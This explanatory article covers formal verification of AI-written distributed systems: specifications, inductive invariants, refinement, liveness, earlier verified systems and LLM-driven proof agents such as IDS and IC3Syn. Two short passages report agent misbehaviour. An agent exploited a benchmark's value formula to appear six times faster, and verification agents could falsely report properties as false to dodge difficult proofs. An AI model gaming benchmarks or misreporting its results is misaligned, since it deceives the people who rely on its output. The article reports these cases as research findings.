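# Can formally verified AI-generated code provide guarantees about distributed systems and simulations?

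## What a machine-checked guarantee says

Formal verification means proving that a program does what a precise written statement requires, with a computer checking each step of the proof. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, traces the idea from a paper proof by Alan Turing in 1949 to the first software tools of the early 1970s. For most of the time since then, the effort required has kept formal verification rare. The operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) puts the effort of proving them correct at 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line.

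AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as compilers and proof checkers, can now write programs and proofs together. It is especially hard to say exactly what such a proof guarantees for distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network, and for simulations, in which a program calculates how something such as an epidemic or a living cell changes over time.

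Agents write code faster than people can read it. Osmani (2026) reports that over 30% of senior developers were shipping mostly AI-generated code by early 2026. LeadDev, a trade publication, describes human oversight as a growing bottleneck and cites data from CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review. In 470 proposed changes to open-source projects, CodeRabbit found an average of 10.83 issues per AI-written change and 6.45 per human-written one. Kleppmann argues that agents should deliver a proof along with the code, so that nobody has to read the code.

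Tests alone cannot guarantee correctness when there are too many possible inputs to try. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) describes a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs of inputs, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones it will need, so all of them have to be right. Systems with more components are also less likely to be correct. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole system is correct with probability of about p<sup>N</sup>, which is only 37% for a thousand components at 99.9% each. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs "but never to show ...", and that the only hope was to reason about the mechanism's internal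 structure.

### A counter with two axioms

A very small program is enough to show the pieces. Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, a paper on AI agents that write distributed systems with their proofs, introduce the subject with a counter. It has a starting state, `init`, and two operations: `inc` adds one to the count and `read` returns it. The *specification*, the precise mathematical statement of what the program must do, consists of these names and two axioms:

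- read(init) = 0
- read(inc(s)) = read(s) + 1, for every state s

The specification doesn't fix how the program stores the count. That is left to the *implementation*, the code that runs. One implementation stores a list that starts empty. `inc` adds an element to the front, and `read` returns the length. Another implementation stores a number. Both are correct, but the number is more efficient.

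The *proof* connects the code to the axioms. For the list version, the first axiom becomes the claim that the empty list has length zero, and the second that adding an element to a list increases its length by one. Both follow from the definition of length in a line or two. Anyone using the counter can then reason from the axioms alone and prove by induction that, for every n, n increments from the start lead to a reading of n. If a programmer wrote an `inc` that left the list unchanged, the second axiom would require some length to equal itself plus one, which cannot be proved.

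The fourth piece is the *proof checker*, the program that accepts or rejects each step. Agarwal and colleagues use Rocq (formerly Coq); Lean and Isabelle are alternatives. Rocq also accepts unfinished files with marked placeholders for missing proofs. This is useful during the work, but an accepted file proves the theorem only once all the placeholders are gone.

According to *Lecture 15* (2026), from MIT's graduate course on distributed systems, people have to trust the specification and the checker but not the proof, because a wrong proof fails the check. So it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Necula and Lee's *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) describes a scheme that relies on this. An untrusted party gives an operating system machine code and a proof that the code obeys a published safety policy, and the operating system checks the proof before running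 the code. Kleppmann makes the same point about language models, noting that if one invents a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again.

### The conditional form of a guarantee

Every guarantee of this kind is a conditional. If the environment assumptions hold, and if the code behaves as its formal model describes, then every run meets the specification. An *environment assumption* is a condition on the network, clocks, hardware, users or other systems that the proof takes for granted. A *formal model* is a mathematical description of how the system behaves, and it is the thing the theorem is about. With M for the formal model, E for the assumptions and S for the specification, the checker accepts a proof of this statement:

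*for every run r of M, if E holds of r, then S holds of r.*

Applying the theorem to a machine in a data centre also requires assuming that every run of the real system is a run of M. The formal model must therefore include all behaviour that occurs in practice. It may also allow behaviour that never occurs, which only makes the proof harder.

Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* defines formal verification in the same conditional way, as asking whether code can ever violate its specification, given some assumptions about the operating system and the inputs. Dijkstra had already answered the objection that real computers lack the perfect arithmetic of proofs by saying that the programmer should list the properties the proof needs. One of his programs finds the remainder of a divided by d by repeatedly doubling the divisor and then halving it again. Its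 proof needs only exact integer arithmetic between 0 and 2a. On a machine whose largest integer is smaller than 2a, the proof is still valid, but the program may give a wrong answer.

Four links connect what people want to what a machine does: intent to specification, specification to formal model, formal model to code, and code to running system. The proof checker covers only the link between specification and formal model, so the counter can still fail at any of the others.

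Suppose a shop wants to count its visitors and needs the total to survive a power cut. The two axioms do not cover power cuts, so a counter that restarts from zero after one still satisfies them. This is a gap between intent and specification. Or suppose a programmer copies the proved design by hand into C and stores the count in an unsigned 32-bit variable. After 4,294,967,295 the next increment returns the count to zero, so the C code breaks the second axiom although the formal model never does. Agarwal and colleagues avoid copying by hand by writing the implementation in Rocq's own language and using a tool to translate it into OCaml, an ordinary programming language. They trust the translator, the OCaml toolchain and the runtime without proof. These are part of the *trusted base*, which is everything unproved that must be correct for the proof to hold of the running system.

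The MIT notes give an example of someone overlooking the links. A student claims a course project is free of bugs because it passes all the tests and the thesis behind its protocol contains proofs. According to the notes, the tests are incomplete, the proof could be wrong, and in any case the proof "is not about code".

With enough work, people can use the checker to verify more of the links. seL4's proofs connect its security properties to a specification, the specification to the C code, and, on some processors, the C code to the binary code. Some assumptions remain. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including correct hardware, and says that the theorem no longer covers the system if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. The project says "there are no absolute guarantees" for the physical world, so people have to check assumptions about it by other means.

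### Testing, model checking, solvers and interactive proof

Engineers check for errors in several ways, and passing each check means something different. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, describes how Amazon's cloud division uses these methods side by side.

*Testing* runs the code on chosen inputs. For the counter, a test might call `inc` three times and check that the result is 3. Amazon's database engineers do this on a large scale. They generate random data and queries, run them on a database split across many machines, and compare the answers with those of the unsplit version. Unlike every method below, testing exercises the real code on a real machine, including the compiler, so it can catch a failure in a part of the system that no theorem covers. But a passing test is evidence only about the runs that took place.

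*Model checking* explores every reachable state of a formal model, usually one of bounded size. With the counter capped at 1,000, a model checker would visit 1,001 states and report any that broke a rule. Amazon used this method when it changed its storage service S3 so that a read that follows a write always returns the new data. The engineers described the design as a set of state machines that send each other messages. A state machine is a set of possible states and the allowed steps between them. The tool found several design errors early in development, but it checked only the design, so a programmer could still have made a mistake in turning it into code. A bounded search also doesn't cover what happens beyond the bound.

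*Automated solvers* take a logical formula and try to prove or disprove it without help. In the language Dafny, a programmer writes conditions next to the code, and Dafny turns them into formulas for a solver called Z3. In the MIT notes' example, a sorting routine, the programmer states that the result must be in order and contain the same elements as before, and adds conditions that stay true each time a loop repeats. When the lecturer puts a bug into the routine, verification fails. Successful verification covers all inputs, as a proof does. But the solver can also fail to prove a true statement, and the programmer then has to supply more hints.

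In *interactive proof*, a person or an AI agent writes the argument and the machine checks it. Ringer and colleagues reserve the term "proof assistant" for tools that produce a complete proof object that a small core program, the kernel, can verify. By their definition, Dafny and Z3 are not proof assistants. With a proof assistant, one has to trust a small kernel rather than a large and intricate solver, and the seL4 project likewise rates Z3 below Isabelle for assurance. Interactive proof is laborious. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, began as about 35,000 lines of Rocq, of which 87% were specification and proof.

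CompCert also offers some evidence that the work of verification is useful in practice. Ringer and colleagues report that Csmith, a tool that generates random test programs, found 79 bugs in the compiler GCC and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert. The theorem does not cover the rest of CompCert.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed in effect that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose some procedure could always tell whether a program is a correct counter. Take any program A with an input i, and build a new program that first runs A on i, throws away the result, and then acts as a correct counter. The new program is a correct counter exactly when A eventually stops, so the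 procedure would decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. No verification tool can therefore be guaranteed to succeed on whatever code somebody has already written. The theorem still allows guarantees for new code, because a programmer can choose to write a program that has a proof, and checking a finished proof is a mechanical task that always ends. Dijkstra's *ACM Turing Lecture 1972* recommended that people let program and proof "grow hand in hand" and keep to programs they can reason about. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the same reasoning to AI systems. They argue that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary system has a desired property, but that one can build infinitely many systems that have it by starting from a few proved parts and combining them in ways that preserve the property.

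### Coupled systems

A *distributed system* is a group of computers that each hold their own data and coordinate only by sending messages. The network may delay messages, lose them or deliver them out of order, and any computer may crash. Such a system is coupled, meaning that what one computer should do next depends on messages from the others, so correctness is a property of all of them running together. The number of ways their steps can interleave grows very fast. Three computers that take ten steps each can take them in about 5.5 trillion orders.

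When several machines keep copies of the counter, a client can add one at the first machine, then read from the second before the update arrives, so the count appears to have gone backwards. Agarwal and colleagues replace the second axiom with a condition on whole executions, that a client that increments and then reads must see its own increments. A single stored number is no longer enough, so each machine keeps a separate tally for every client. The client sends the number of increments it has made, so the machine can check whether it is up to date enough to answer.

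A *simulation* is a program that starts from a description of some system at one moment and calculates its state a little later, over and over. The equations or rules it follows form a *scientific model*. For an epidemic, a very simple one divides a population into susceptible people S, infected people I and recovered people R, and advances them by a time step h:

- new S = S − hβSI
- new I = I + hβSI − hγI
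- new R = R + hγI

Here β sets how easily the infection spreads and γ sets how quickly people recover. Coupling means that the change in one quantity depends on the values of the others. The term βSI moves people from S to I, so an error in I at one step changes S at the next, which in turn affects I.

It is easy to prove that this program keeps the total population constant for any values of β and γ, because the three changes add up to zero. The theorem therefore holds even when β is wildly wrong for the disease, an error that only *validation*, the comparison of a scientific model's output with observations, can reveal. The theorem also rests on the environment assumption that arithmetic is exact, but computers round their results. Dijkstra admits that his group blundered in handling rounding when it implemented the language ALGOL 60. To help people whose calculations never quite settled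 on one value, the group made the test "x = y" come out true for two numbers that differed only in the last stored digit. As a result, a = b and b = c no longer implied a = c, programmers could conclude almost nothing from an equality, and the group soon changed it back.

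## How a distributed protocol is proved correct

To prove something about a distributed system, one first describes the whole system, including the network, as a single state machine. Its state consists of the data on every computer plus every message that has been sent but not yet delivered. Each step changes a small part of this state, for example when one computer receives a message. The model allows any possible step to come next, so a theorem about all its runs covers every order in which messages can arrive.

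### A lock server as states and steps

A lock server makes sure that only one computer at a time uses something, such as a file that two programs must not change at once. Wilcox, Woos and colleagues (2015), in *Verdi*, a framework for proving distributed systems correct in Rocq, use a lock server as their running example. In a simplified version, one server looks after one lock for n clients. The lock can be free at the server (F), in a grant message on its way to client i (G<sub>i</sub>), held by client i (H<sub>i</sub>), or in a release message on its way back from client i (R<sub>i</sub>). The formal model has one yes-or-no variable for each of these places. At the start F is "yes" and all the others are "no". There are four kinds of step:

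| Step | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The server grants the lock to client i | F is yes | F becomes no, G<sub>i</sub> becomes yes |
| Client i receives the grant | G<sub>i</sub> is yes | G<sub>i</sub> becomes no, H<sub>i</sub> becomes yes |
| Client i releases the lock | H<sub>i</sub> is yes | H<sub>i</sub> becomes no, R<sub>i</sub> becomes yes |
| The server receives the release | R<sub>i</sub> is yes | R<sub>i</sub> becomes no, F becomes yes |

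The safety property is that no two clients ever hold the lock at the same time.

The 3n+1 variables have 2<sup>3n+1</sup> conceivable states, but the system can reach only 3n+1 of them, because either the lock is free or it is in one of three places for one of the n clients. For two clients that is 7 states out of 128, and for ten clients it is 31 out of about 2.1 billion. A proof that covers every n has to show that all the reachable states are safe without listing them.

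### From the safety property to an inductive invariant

The usual method is induction, which means showing that a property is true at the start and that every step preserves it. Such a property is called an *inductive invariant*, and it is true in every reachable state.

The lock server's safety property passes the first test but not the second. In one state, client 1 holds the lock while a grant travels to client 2. The property is true because only one client holds the lock, but when client 2 receives the grant, both hold it. With two clients, 96 of the 128 states satisfy the safety property, and 32 of those 96 can lead to a violation in one step. The lock server is correct because it never reaches any of those 32 states, but the induction may assume only the safety property, which does not exclude them.

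So the property has to be stronger. One could add that no grant is in flight while a client holds the lock. This excludes the 32 states, but now the new condition needs a proof too, and it fails in a state where client 1 holds the lock and F is also "yes", because the server can then send a grant. If one excludes that as well, the next problem is a state where client 1 holds the lock while a release from client 2 is on its way to the server. After a few rounds the pattern is clear. The lock is like a token that moves from place to place, and exactly one token exists. Counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and adding over all clients:

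*F + ΣG<sub>i</sub> + ΣH<sub>i</sub> + ΣR<sub>i</sub> = 1*

The statement that the sum is 1 is an inductive invariant. It holds at the start because F is 1 and everything else is 0. Each of the four steps needs a 1 at the place the token leaves. Since the sum is 1, every other place must be 0, including the place the token moves to. The step swaps these two values, so the sum is still 1. Two clients holding the lock would make the sum at least 2, so the safety property follows. The argument works for any number of clients.

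The lock server in *Verdi* also keeps a queue of waiting clients, with the current holder at the head, so its invariant has more parts. Any client that holds the lock must be at the head of the queue. At most one grant or release message may be in flight. A grant must be addressed to the client at the head, a release must come from that client, and the client must not hold the lock while either message is in flight. The Rocq proof that the invariant is inductive and implies safety takes about 500 lines.

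### When the network delivers a grant twice

Now suppose the network can deliver a grant and also keep a copy of it in flight. This adds a fifth kind of step, in which H<sub>i</sub> becomes "yes" and G<sub>i</sub> stays "yes". The proof fails because this step raises the sum from 1 to 2, and the invariant requires it to stay 1.

A proof can fail even when the protocol is correct, because a different invariant might work. But this protocol is wrong, and seven steps lead to a violation. The server grants the lock to client 1, which receives the grant while a copy of the message remains in the network. Client 1 releases the lock, and the server receives the release. The server then grants the lock to client 2, which receives the grant. Finally, the old copy reaches client 1, and both clients hold the lock.

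Wilcox and colleagues describe a similar failure with a duplicated release message. If the client reacquires the lock before the second copy arrives, the server treats that copy as a release of the new acquisition. Most programmers would never see this, because TCP, the internet's usual transport protocol, discards duplicates. The original theorem is still true, but it depends on the environment assumption that the network never duplicates a message.

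To fix this, each sender gives every message a new number, and each receiver keeps a list of the senders and numbers it has seen and ignores repeats. The invariant holds again if we count each numbered message once, and only until its receiver accepts it. Wilcox and colleagues proved in 576 lines that adding this numbering to any system preserves every property of its visible inputs and outputs. They then applied that result to the lock server instead of redoing its proof.

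### Checking small instances and proving all of them

A model checker can check the two-client lock server without an invariant. It visits the seven reachable states and finds no violation. If the network can duplicate grants, it finds the seven-step failure.

But a model checker can miss errors that appear only in systems larger than the ones it tried. Suppose a group of computers elects a leader, each computer has one vote, and a programmer has written that three votes are enough to win. With up to five computers, any two sets of three voters overlap, so there can't be two leaders. A model checker would approve the rule for three, four and five computers. With six, two candidates can get three votes each, and both would win. Someone trying to prove the rule correct for any number of computers would get stuck trying to show that two winning sets always share a voter, which would be true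 if winning required a majority.

The number of reachable states usually grows much faster with the size of the instance than it does in the simplified lock server, which limits how large an instance can be checked. If the server keeps a queue, ten waiting clients can stand in 3,628,800 different orders, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. This growth is called state explosion. If messages are numbered without limit, the set of reachable states is infinite. Engineers use the language TLA+ to describe systems as states and steps. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) notes that TLA+'s standard model checker, TLC, can handle only small configurations.

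### Refinement: two copies that behave like one store

One safety property covers most of what people want from a lock, but a list of properties for a database could easily leave something out. *Refinement* replaces the list with a simple abstract system whose behaviour is acceptable by definition, and a proof that the detailed system never does anything the abstract one could not do.

For example, a store might keep its data on two computers in case one is lost. The abstract system is a single table with two operations, put and get, which take effect immediately. In a design that Wilcox and colleagues proved correct, users send all requests to one computer, the primary. When a user asks it to set x to 5, the primary forwards the request to the other computer, the backup. The backup sets its own x to 5 and sends an acknowledgement. The primary sets its x to 5 and replies to the user only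 after it receives that acknowledgement.

The proof needs a function that maps every state of the detailed system to a state of the abstract one. Here the function can take the primary's table and ignore the rest. Both systems start with an empty table. Forwarding the request and updating the backup don't change the primary's table, so they correspond to no abstract step. The primary's update and reply correspond to one abstract put. By induction, the replies users get from the two computers could have come from a single store.

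Suppose x starts at 0, and a programmer makes the store faster by letting users read from the backup too. After the backup sets x to 5, but before the acknowledgement arrives, one user can read 5 from the backup and another can then read 0 from the primary. A single store with only one put could never return the new value and then the old one, so no function can show that the faster version is a refinement.

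When several computers hold copies of the store, no single one can represent the abstract store, because any of them may crash or fall behind. *IronFleet* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2015), a method for proving distributed systems correct in Dafny, lets the abstract system advance as soon as a quorum of the copies (enough that any two quorums overlap) has voted for the next batch of requests, regardless of which copy executes the batch first.

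Refinement also makes the theorem easier to understand. One IronFleet system is a store that spreads its keys over many machines and moves them to balance the load. Its abstract description takes 34 lines and treats the store as an ordinary table. The main invariant treats each key like the lock server's token, with exactly one machine or one message in flight responsible for it.

### Liveness and fairness

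A system that never does anything satisfies the lock server's safety property, which is that two clients never hold the lock at once. If the network loses the grant, all 3n+1 variables are "no" and no further step is possible, so the property still holds even though no client can ever hold the lock again. Similarly, a store that never replies is a refinement of one that does. Ruling this out requires a liveness property, for example that every client eventually gets the lock.

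Liveness proofs need a *fairness* assumption, because the formal model allows runs in which a step is always possible but never happens. *Weak fairness* means that a step that stays possible eventually happens. *Strong fairness* means that a step that keeps becoming possible eventually happens, even if it is impossible in between.

In the lock server, weak fairness is enough to show that a grant arrives, because its delivery stays possible until it happens. For the release step, weak fairness amounts to assuming that no client keeps the lock forever. But weak fairness is not enough to show that client 2 ever gets the lock, because the server could choose client 1 every time. Each time it does, granting the lock to client 2 stops being possible, so weak fairness never forces that step. One fix is to assume strong fairness for the grants. Another is to have the server serve waiting clients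 in order, using a queue like the one in *Verdi*.

Liveness is harder to prove than safety. Hawblitzel and colleagues explain that a safety proof can look at two neighbouring states at a time, whereas a liveness proof is about infinite runs. They break the argument into a chain of claims that one condition eventually leads to another, and prove most of the links with a rule from Leslie Lamport, who created TLA+. For the claim that a grant in flight leads to the client holding the lock, the rule requires three facts:

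- The grant stays in flight until the client holds the lock.
- Delivering the grant makes the client hold the lock.
- The network keeps carrying out deliveries.

Hawblitzel and colleagues prove that a client of their replicated system eventually gets a reply if it keeps sending its request. They assume that, from some point on, a quorum of the copies keeps running at some minimum speed, messages among them and to the client arrive within some maximum delay, and no copy in the quorum receives packets faster than it can handle. They also assume that these computers' clocks are accurate to within some bound. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because no agreement protocol can guarantee progress under arbitrary conditions.

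### IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar

In three projects published in 2015 and 2016, researchers extended proofs like these to executable code, writing the proofs by hand. Other researchers later found bugs in all three, in parts the proofs didn't cover.

In the IronFleet project, Hawblitzel and colleagues at Microsoft Research proved safety and liveness for the replicated system and the key-value store that spreads its keys over machines. They report 5,114 lines of executable code and 39,253 lines of proof. The work took about 3.7 person-years, including developing the method. Both systems worked the first time the team ran them, and the replicated one reached a peak throughput within a factor of 2.4 of an unverified equivalent. The formal model treats receiving, computing and sending as one indivisible step, but on real computers these steps overlap. The team argued on paper that such a run can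 always be reordered into an equivalent one without overlaps, provided that each computer does all its receiving before its sending in every step. Dafny checks that the code meets this condition, but does not check the reordering argument.

The largest proof in *Verdi* concerns Raft, a protocol in which a group of computers elects a leader to decide the order of the users' commands. The theorem is that the group behaves like a single machine, even if computers crash and restart and the network loses, duplicates or reorders messages. In 2015 Wilcox and colleagues proved this on the assumption that all the computers execute the same commands in the same order. Woos, Wilcox and colleagues proved that assumption in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (2016). The complete proof has about 50,000 lines for 530 lines of code, and covers safety but not liveness.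 The work also exposed a bug that ordinary testing would probably have missed, which could make computers delete commands the group had already committed to after a complicated sequence of failures.

*Chapar* (Lesani, Bell and Chlipala, 2016) deals with stores that give a weaker guarantee, called causal consistency, so that they can keep working when the network splits. If Alice uploads a photo and then writes a post about it, anyone who can see the post can also see the photo. *Chapar* proves in Rocq that two store designs from the research literature refine an abstract store with this guarantee. The formal model needs no special steps for failures, because a lost message is one that the network never delivers and a crashed computer is one that takes no more steps. To avoid repeating a long proof for each design, the paper proves once that four conditions are sufficient for refinement, and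 then proves only that each store meets them. The most important condition is that a computer applies an update only after it has applied everything the update depends on.

### Why the invariant was the hard part

Checking an invariant is largely routine, with one case for each kind of step. Finding one is harder, because it must exclude every unreachable state that leads to a violation and still hold in every state the system does reach. Each clause added to strengthen the invariant needs its own proof, which may require further clauses.

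The Raft proof needed 90 invariants. Woos and colleagues started from a proof on paper, translated it into Rocq until they got stuck on a missing detail, changed the plan, and then repaired all the proofs the change had broken. They spent most of their time on repairs, and over about 18 months they developed methods for reducing this work. The invariants depend on each other because the parts of the protocol do. For example, electing a leader can affect commands that have already been executed, because a new leader with an incomplete record could undo a command that users have already seen take effect.

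Sometimes the invariant also has to include information that the program doesn't store. Raft must never have two leaders in the same term, which is the period between one election and the next. This can't happen because each leader needs votes from a majority, any two majorities share at least one computer, and that computer votes only once per term. But a running Raft computer stores only its latest vote, so Woos and colleagues added a full history of votes to the formal model, as extra variables that exist only for the proof.

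### Language models that propose invariants

Language models can guess invariants, and a wrong guess is harmless as long as a solver or proof checker tests it. In *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*, Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant for two-phase commit, a protocol in which computers vote on whether to carry out a transaction. They checked each answer and returned a counterexample whenever it failed, but ran out of time after 44 attempts. Many of the proposed clauses were correct, but the language model kept adding some that were too strong, and the counterexamples did not show which ones. One clause wrongly stated that the coordinator sends an abort signal only if some computer has not voted yes. The coordinator also aborts if a computer votes yes and then crashes.

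Their tool, IC3Syn, asks for much less at a time. It follows IC3, an older algorithm that builds an invariant clause by clause:

1. A solver-based model checker looks for a state that satisfies all the clauses so far but can lead to a violation in one step.
2. It searches backwards from that state. If the search gets back to a starting state, the protocol really is unsafe.
3. Otherwise, the language model receives the bad state and proposes 10 to 15 clauses that would exclude it.
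4. TLC throws out any clause that is false in a reachable state of a small instance, and the solver checks that the protocol's steps preserve the clauses that remain.

On the simplified lock server, the bad state might be that client 1 holds the lock while a grant is in transit to client 2. A clause that excludes only this state would make little progress. The clause "at most one token exists" excludes it and all the other bad states, and the hope is that a language model given the protocol will propose a similarly general clause. For two-phase commit, IC3Syn found an invariant in 171 seconds with two calls to the language model.

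Cao and colleagues tested 29 protocols, including three lock servers. IC3Syn found an invariant for all 29, and the language model alone found one for 23. With a weaker language model, Gemini 3 Flash, IC3Syn still found invariants for 27, so much of the improvement comes from how it divides up the task. IC3PO, an earlier tool that uses no language model, solved 26 and was usually faster, taking 2 seconds on a lock server that took IC3Syn 90. The language model helped most on the hardest protocols. For example, IC3Syn took 75 minutes to solve one based on how MongoDB changes the set of computers that hold its data, and none of the four earlier tools in the comparison solved it. All 29 protocols come from public benchmark collections, so the language model may have seen some of the answers in training. The proofs would still hold, but IC3Syn might do less well on a new protocol.

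IC3Syn searches only small instances, so Cao and colleagues then used TLAPS, a proof system for TLA+, to confirm that all 29 invariants are inductive for instances of every size. AI agents did most of this work too, including writing the entire MongoDB proof, which is over 3,000 lines long.

*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for algorithms in general. The AI agent Claude Code proposes invariants and tests them before trying to prove anything. It checks whether each invariant holds in practice, and whether a step can lead from a state that satisfies it to one that does not.

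Strelbytska and colleagues tested AI agents on a much larger collection of formal models in TLA+, covering liveness as well as safety. They wrote a program that translates each model and one of its properties into Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust. The agents proved 3,094 of the 5,160 usable problems this produced. When a language model did the translation instead, the agents proved 492 of a sample of 500 problems that they had already proved in the first translation. Some properties in the collection are false as written, often because they depend on an assumption that appears only in the model checker's settings. Agents are therefore allowed to report that a property is false, but they can misuse this option to avoid a difficult proof. A second agent rechecks the counterexample in each report. In one run it rejected the report, and the first agent went on to prove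 the theorem.

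## How AI agents write distributed systems together with their proofs

Kleppmann's December 2025 prediction rests on the cost of proofs. For most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. seL4, for example, needed 23 lines of proof for every line of code. Language models could change that comparison if they can write the proofs. Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if they make things up, because a small checker rejects every invalid proof and the agent has to try again. People could then stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine code that a compiler produces. But he says somebody still has to make sure that the properties in the specification are the ones people care about, which takes expertise, though far less time than writing a proof by hand. When he wrote, an expert also had to guide the language model through the proof, but he thought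 this might change within a few years.

Agarwal and colleagues gave AI agents specifications of distributed stores and asked for a program and a complete proof, with no human help. Ordinary coding agents mostly failed, but the team's own method, Inductive Deductive Synthesis (IDS), mostly succeeded.

### Writing code and proof in small steps

In IDS, the agent writes code and proof together in small steps, with placeholders for unfinished parts, and Rocq checks the file after each step. If the agent wrote the whole program before trying to prove it correct, it would have to produce a very long proof in one go, and would learn only at the end if the design was wrong.

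In each step, the agent defines a piece of code, proves a claim that had a placeholder, or splits a claim into smaller ones with placeholders of their own. If Rocq reports an error, the agent tries to repair the step. If the same error keeps occurring, the agent returns to an earlier version of the file.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a function that checks whether every element of a list is less than a number n. The agent first splits the claim into two cases, an empty list and a list that starts with some x. For the empty list, the function returns "true", which is easy to prove. If x is less than n, the result depends on the rest of the list. If x is not less than n, the agent first tries to skip x and check the rest. Rocq accepts this code, but the proof fails. With n = 3 and a list that contains only 5, the function would return "true", although 5 is not less than 3. The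 agent then changes the function to return "false" whenever x is not less than n, and the proof succeeds.

On a real system the agent can also get stuck without a clear error to fix, so a coordinator tracks how many placeholders remain. After ten checks without progress, it starts a separate language-model session called the proposer, which reads the stuck claims and suggests smaller lemmas (intermediate claims) that would help prove them. After twenty, it starts the reloader, which reads a log of every design so far and why it failed, then writes a new design for a fresh agent.

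The coordinator also translates each complete implementation into OCaml and measures its speed before the proof is finished. Designs that are too slow go back to the reloader. Rewarding speed without a proof is risky. Ion Stoica, one of the paper's co-authors, described a case from another project in a talk, according to Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026), a blogger's workshop notes. An agent had to build the fastest possible key-value store, and one of its versions was six times faster than anything before it. The benchmark generated its values from the keys with a fixed formula, so the agent's version recalculated values instead of storing them. Such a store could not be proved to return what its users put into it.

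### Seven specifications for a key-value store

The seven specifications differ in what they guarantee to clients when several computers, called replicas, hold copies of the data. Suppose Ann posts a comment, Ben reads it and replies, and each page load may reach a different replica.

- *Read-your-writes* means that Ann sees her own comment after posting it.
- *Monotonic reads* means that once Ann has seen Ben's reply, it doesn't disappear when she reloads the page.
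- *Monotonic writes* means that if Ann edits her comment twice, every replica applies the edits in that order.
- *Causal consistency*, the guarantee from *Chapar*, means that anyone who sees Ben's reply can also see Ann's comment.

One specification combines read-your-writes with monotonic writes. Labelled causal consistency lets each client choose some topics and enforces causality only for those. Causal consistency itself has two specifications, the published version from *Chapar* and a new one. Each specification describes a simple abstract store, and the proof must show that the agent's store refines it.

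Agarwal and colleagues ran IDS and two ordinary coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, three times each on every specification, with the same instructions and budget. IDS ran mainly on Codex, so its advantage comes from how it organises the work.

| Specification | Codex | Claude Code | IDS | Hours (IDS) | Cost (IDS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-your-writes | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2 | $52 |
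| Monotonic writes | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3 | $58 |
| Read-your-writes and monotonic writes | 0/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 5 | $93 |
| Monotonic reads | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 7 | $102 |
| Labelled causal consistency | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 10 | $136 |
| Causal consistency (*Chapar*) | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 10 | $148 |
| Causal consistency (new) | 0/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 11 | $155 |

IDS solved all seven specifications and each of the other agents solved two, if two successes out of three count as solving a specification. IDS averaged about 6.9 hours and $106 per specification. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger language models, so ordinary agents might do better today.

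The *Chapar* specification allows a comparison between IDS and people, who needed 9 to 12 months for the original proof. The hardest part is to show that replicas never apply an update before the ones it depends on. At first, IDS kept all the data on a replica in one large object, as the specification does. Any claim about one update then involved every key and every message in transit, and the agent could not break it into parts. The reloader replaced this object with a small table for each key, which records who wrote each value and what that write depended on. The proposer could then split the claim into claims about one message, one table entry and one replica's clock. The result has 100 lines of code and 2,937 lines of proof. Codex and Claude Code kept the layout from the specification and got stuck on the same cases. *Chapar*'s own proof has been public since 2016, so the language model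 may have learned from it, although IDS's design differs from those of *Chapar*'s two stores.

The new store was also up to three times as fast as one of *Chapar*'s. On the other specifications, IDS's stores usually matched or beat experts' handwritten ones. Most of the handwritten stores represent their data as a function from keys to values, and every write wraps another layer around the function, so a read may have to go through the layers left by all earlier writes. IDS forbids data structures that keep growing in this way.

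Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the code or the proof was the hard part. For each of four properties, they had Codex write 100 versions of the code without a proof and pick the best. IDS could prove the chosen code correct for one of the four properties when Codex had the formal specification, and for none when it had only an English description. Code can be correct even if no proof is found, but for monotonic reads and causal consistency a single test scenario exposed an error. In a second experiment, Claude Code received the finished code from IDS and had to write only the proof. It succeeded on four of the seven specifications, so an agent can fail to write a proof even when the code is correct.

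### What happens without each part

To find out which parts of IDS matter, Agarwal and colleagues repeated all 21 runs several times, each time with one part missing.

| Missing part | Successful runs out of 21 |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| General advice on how to write proofs | 19 |
| Reloader | 8 |
| Audit | 7 |
| Proposer | 5 |
| Writing code and proof together | 4 |
| Details of Rocq's errors | 1 |

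Without the details, the agents could learn from Rocq only whether it had accepted the file. That is enough to reject an incorrect proof, and Kleppmann's argument depends only on that. But to complete a proof, the agents also had to know which claim had failed and which facts were available at that point.

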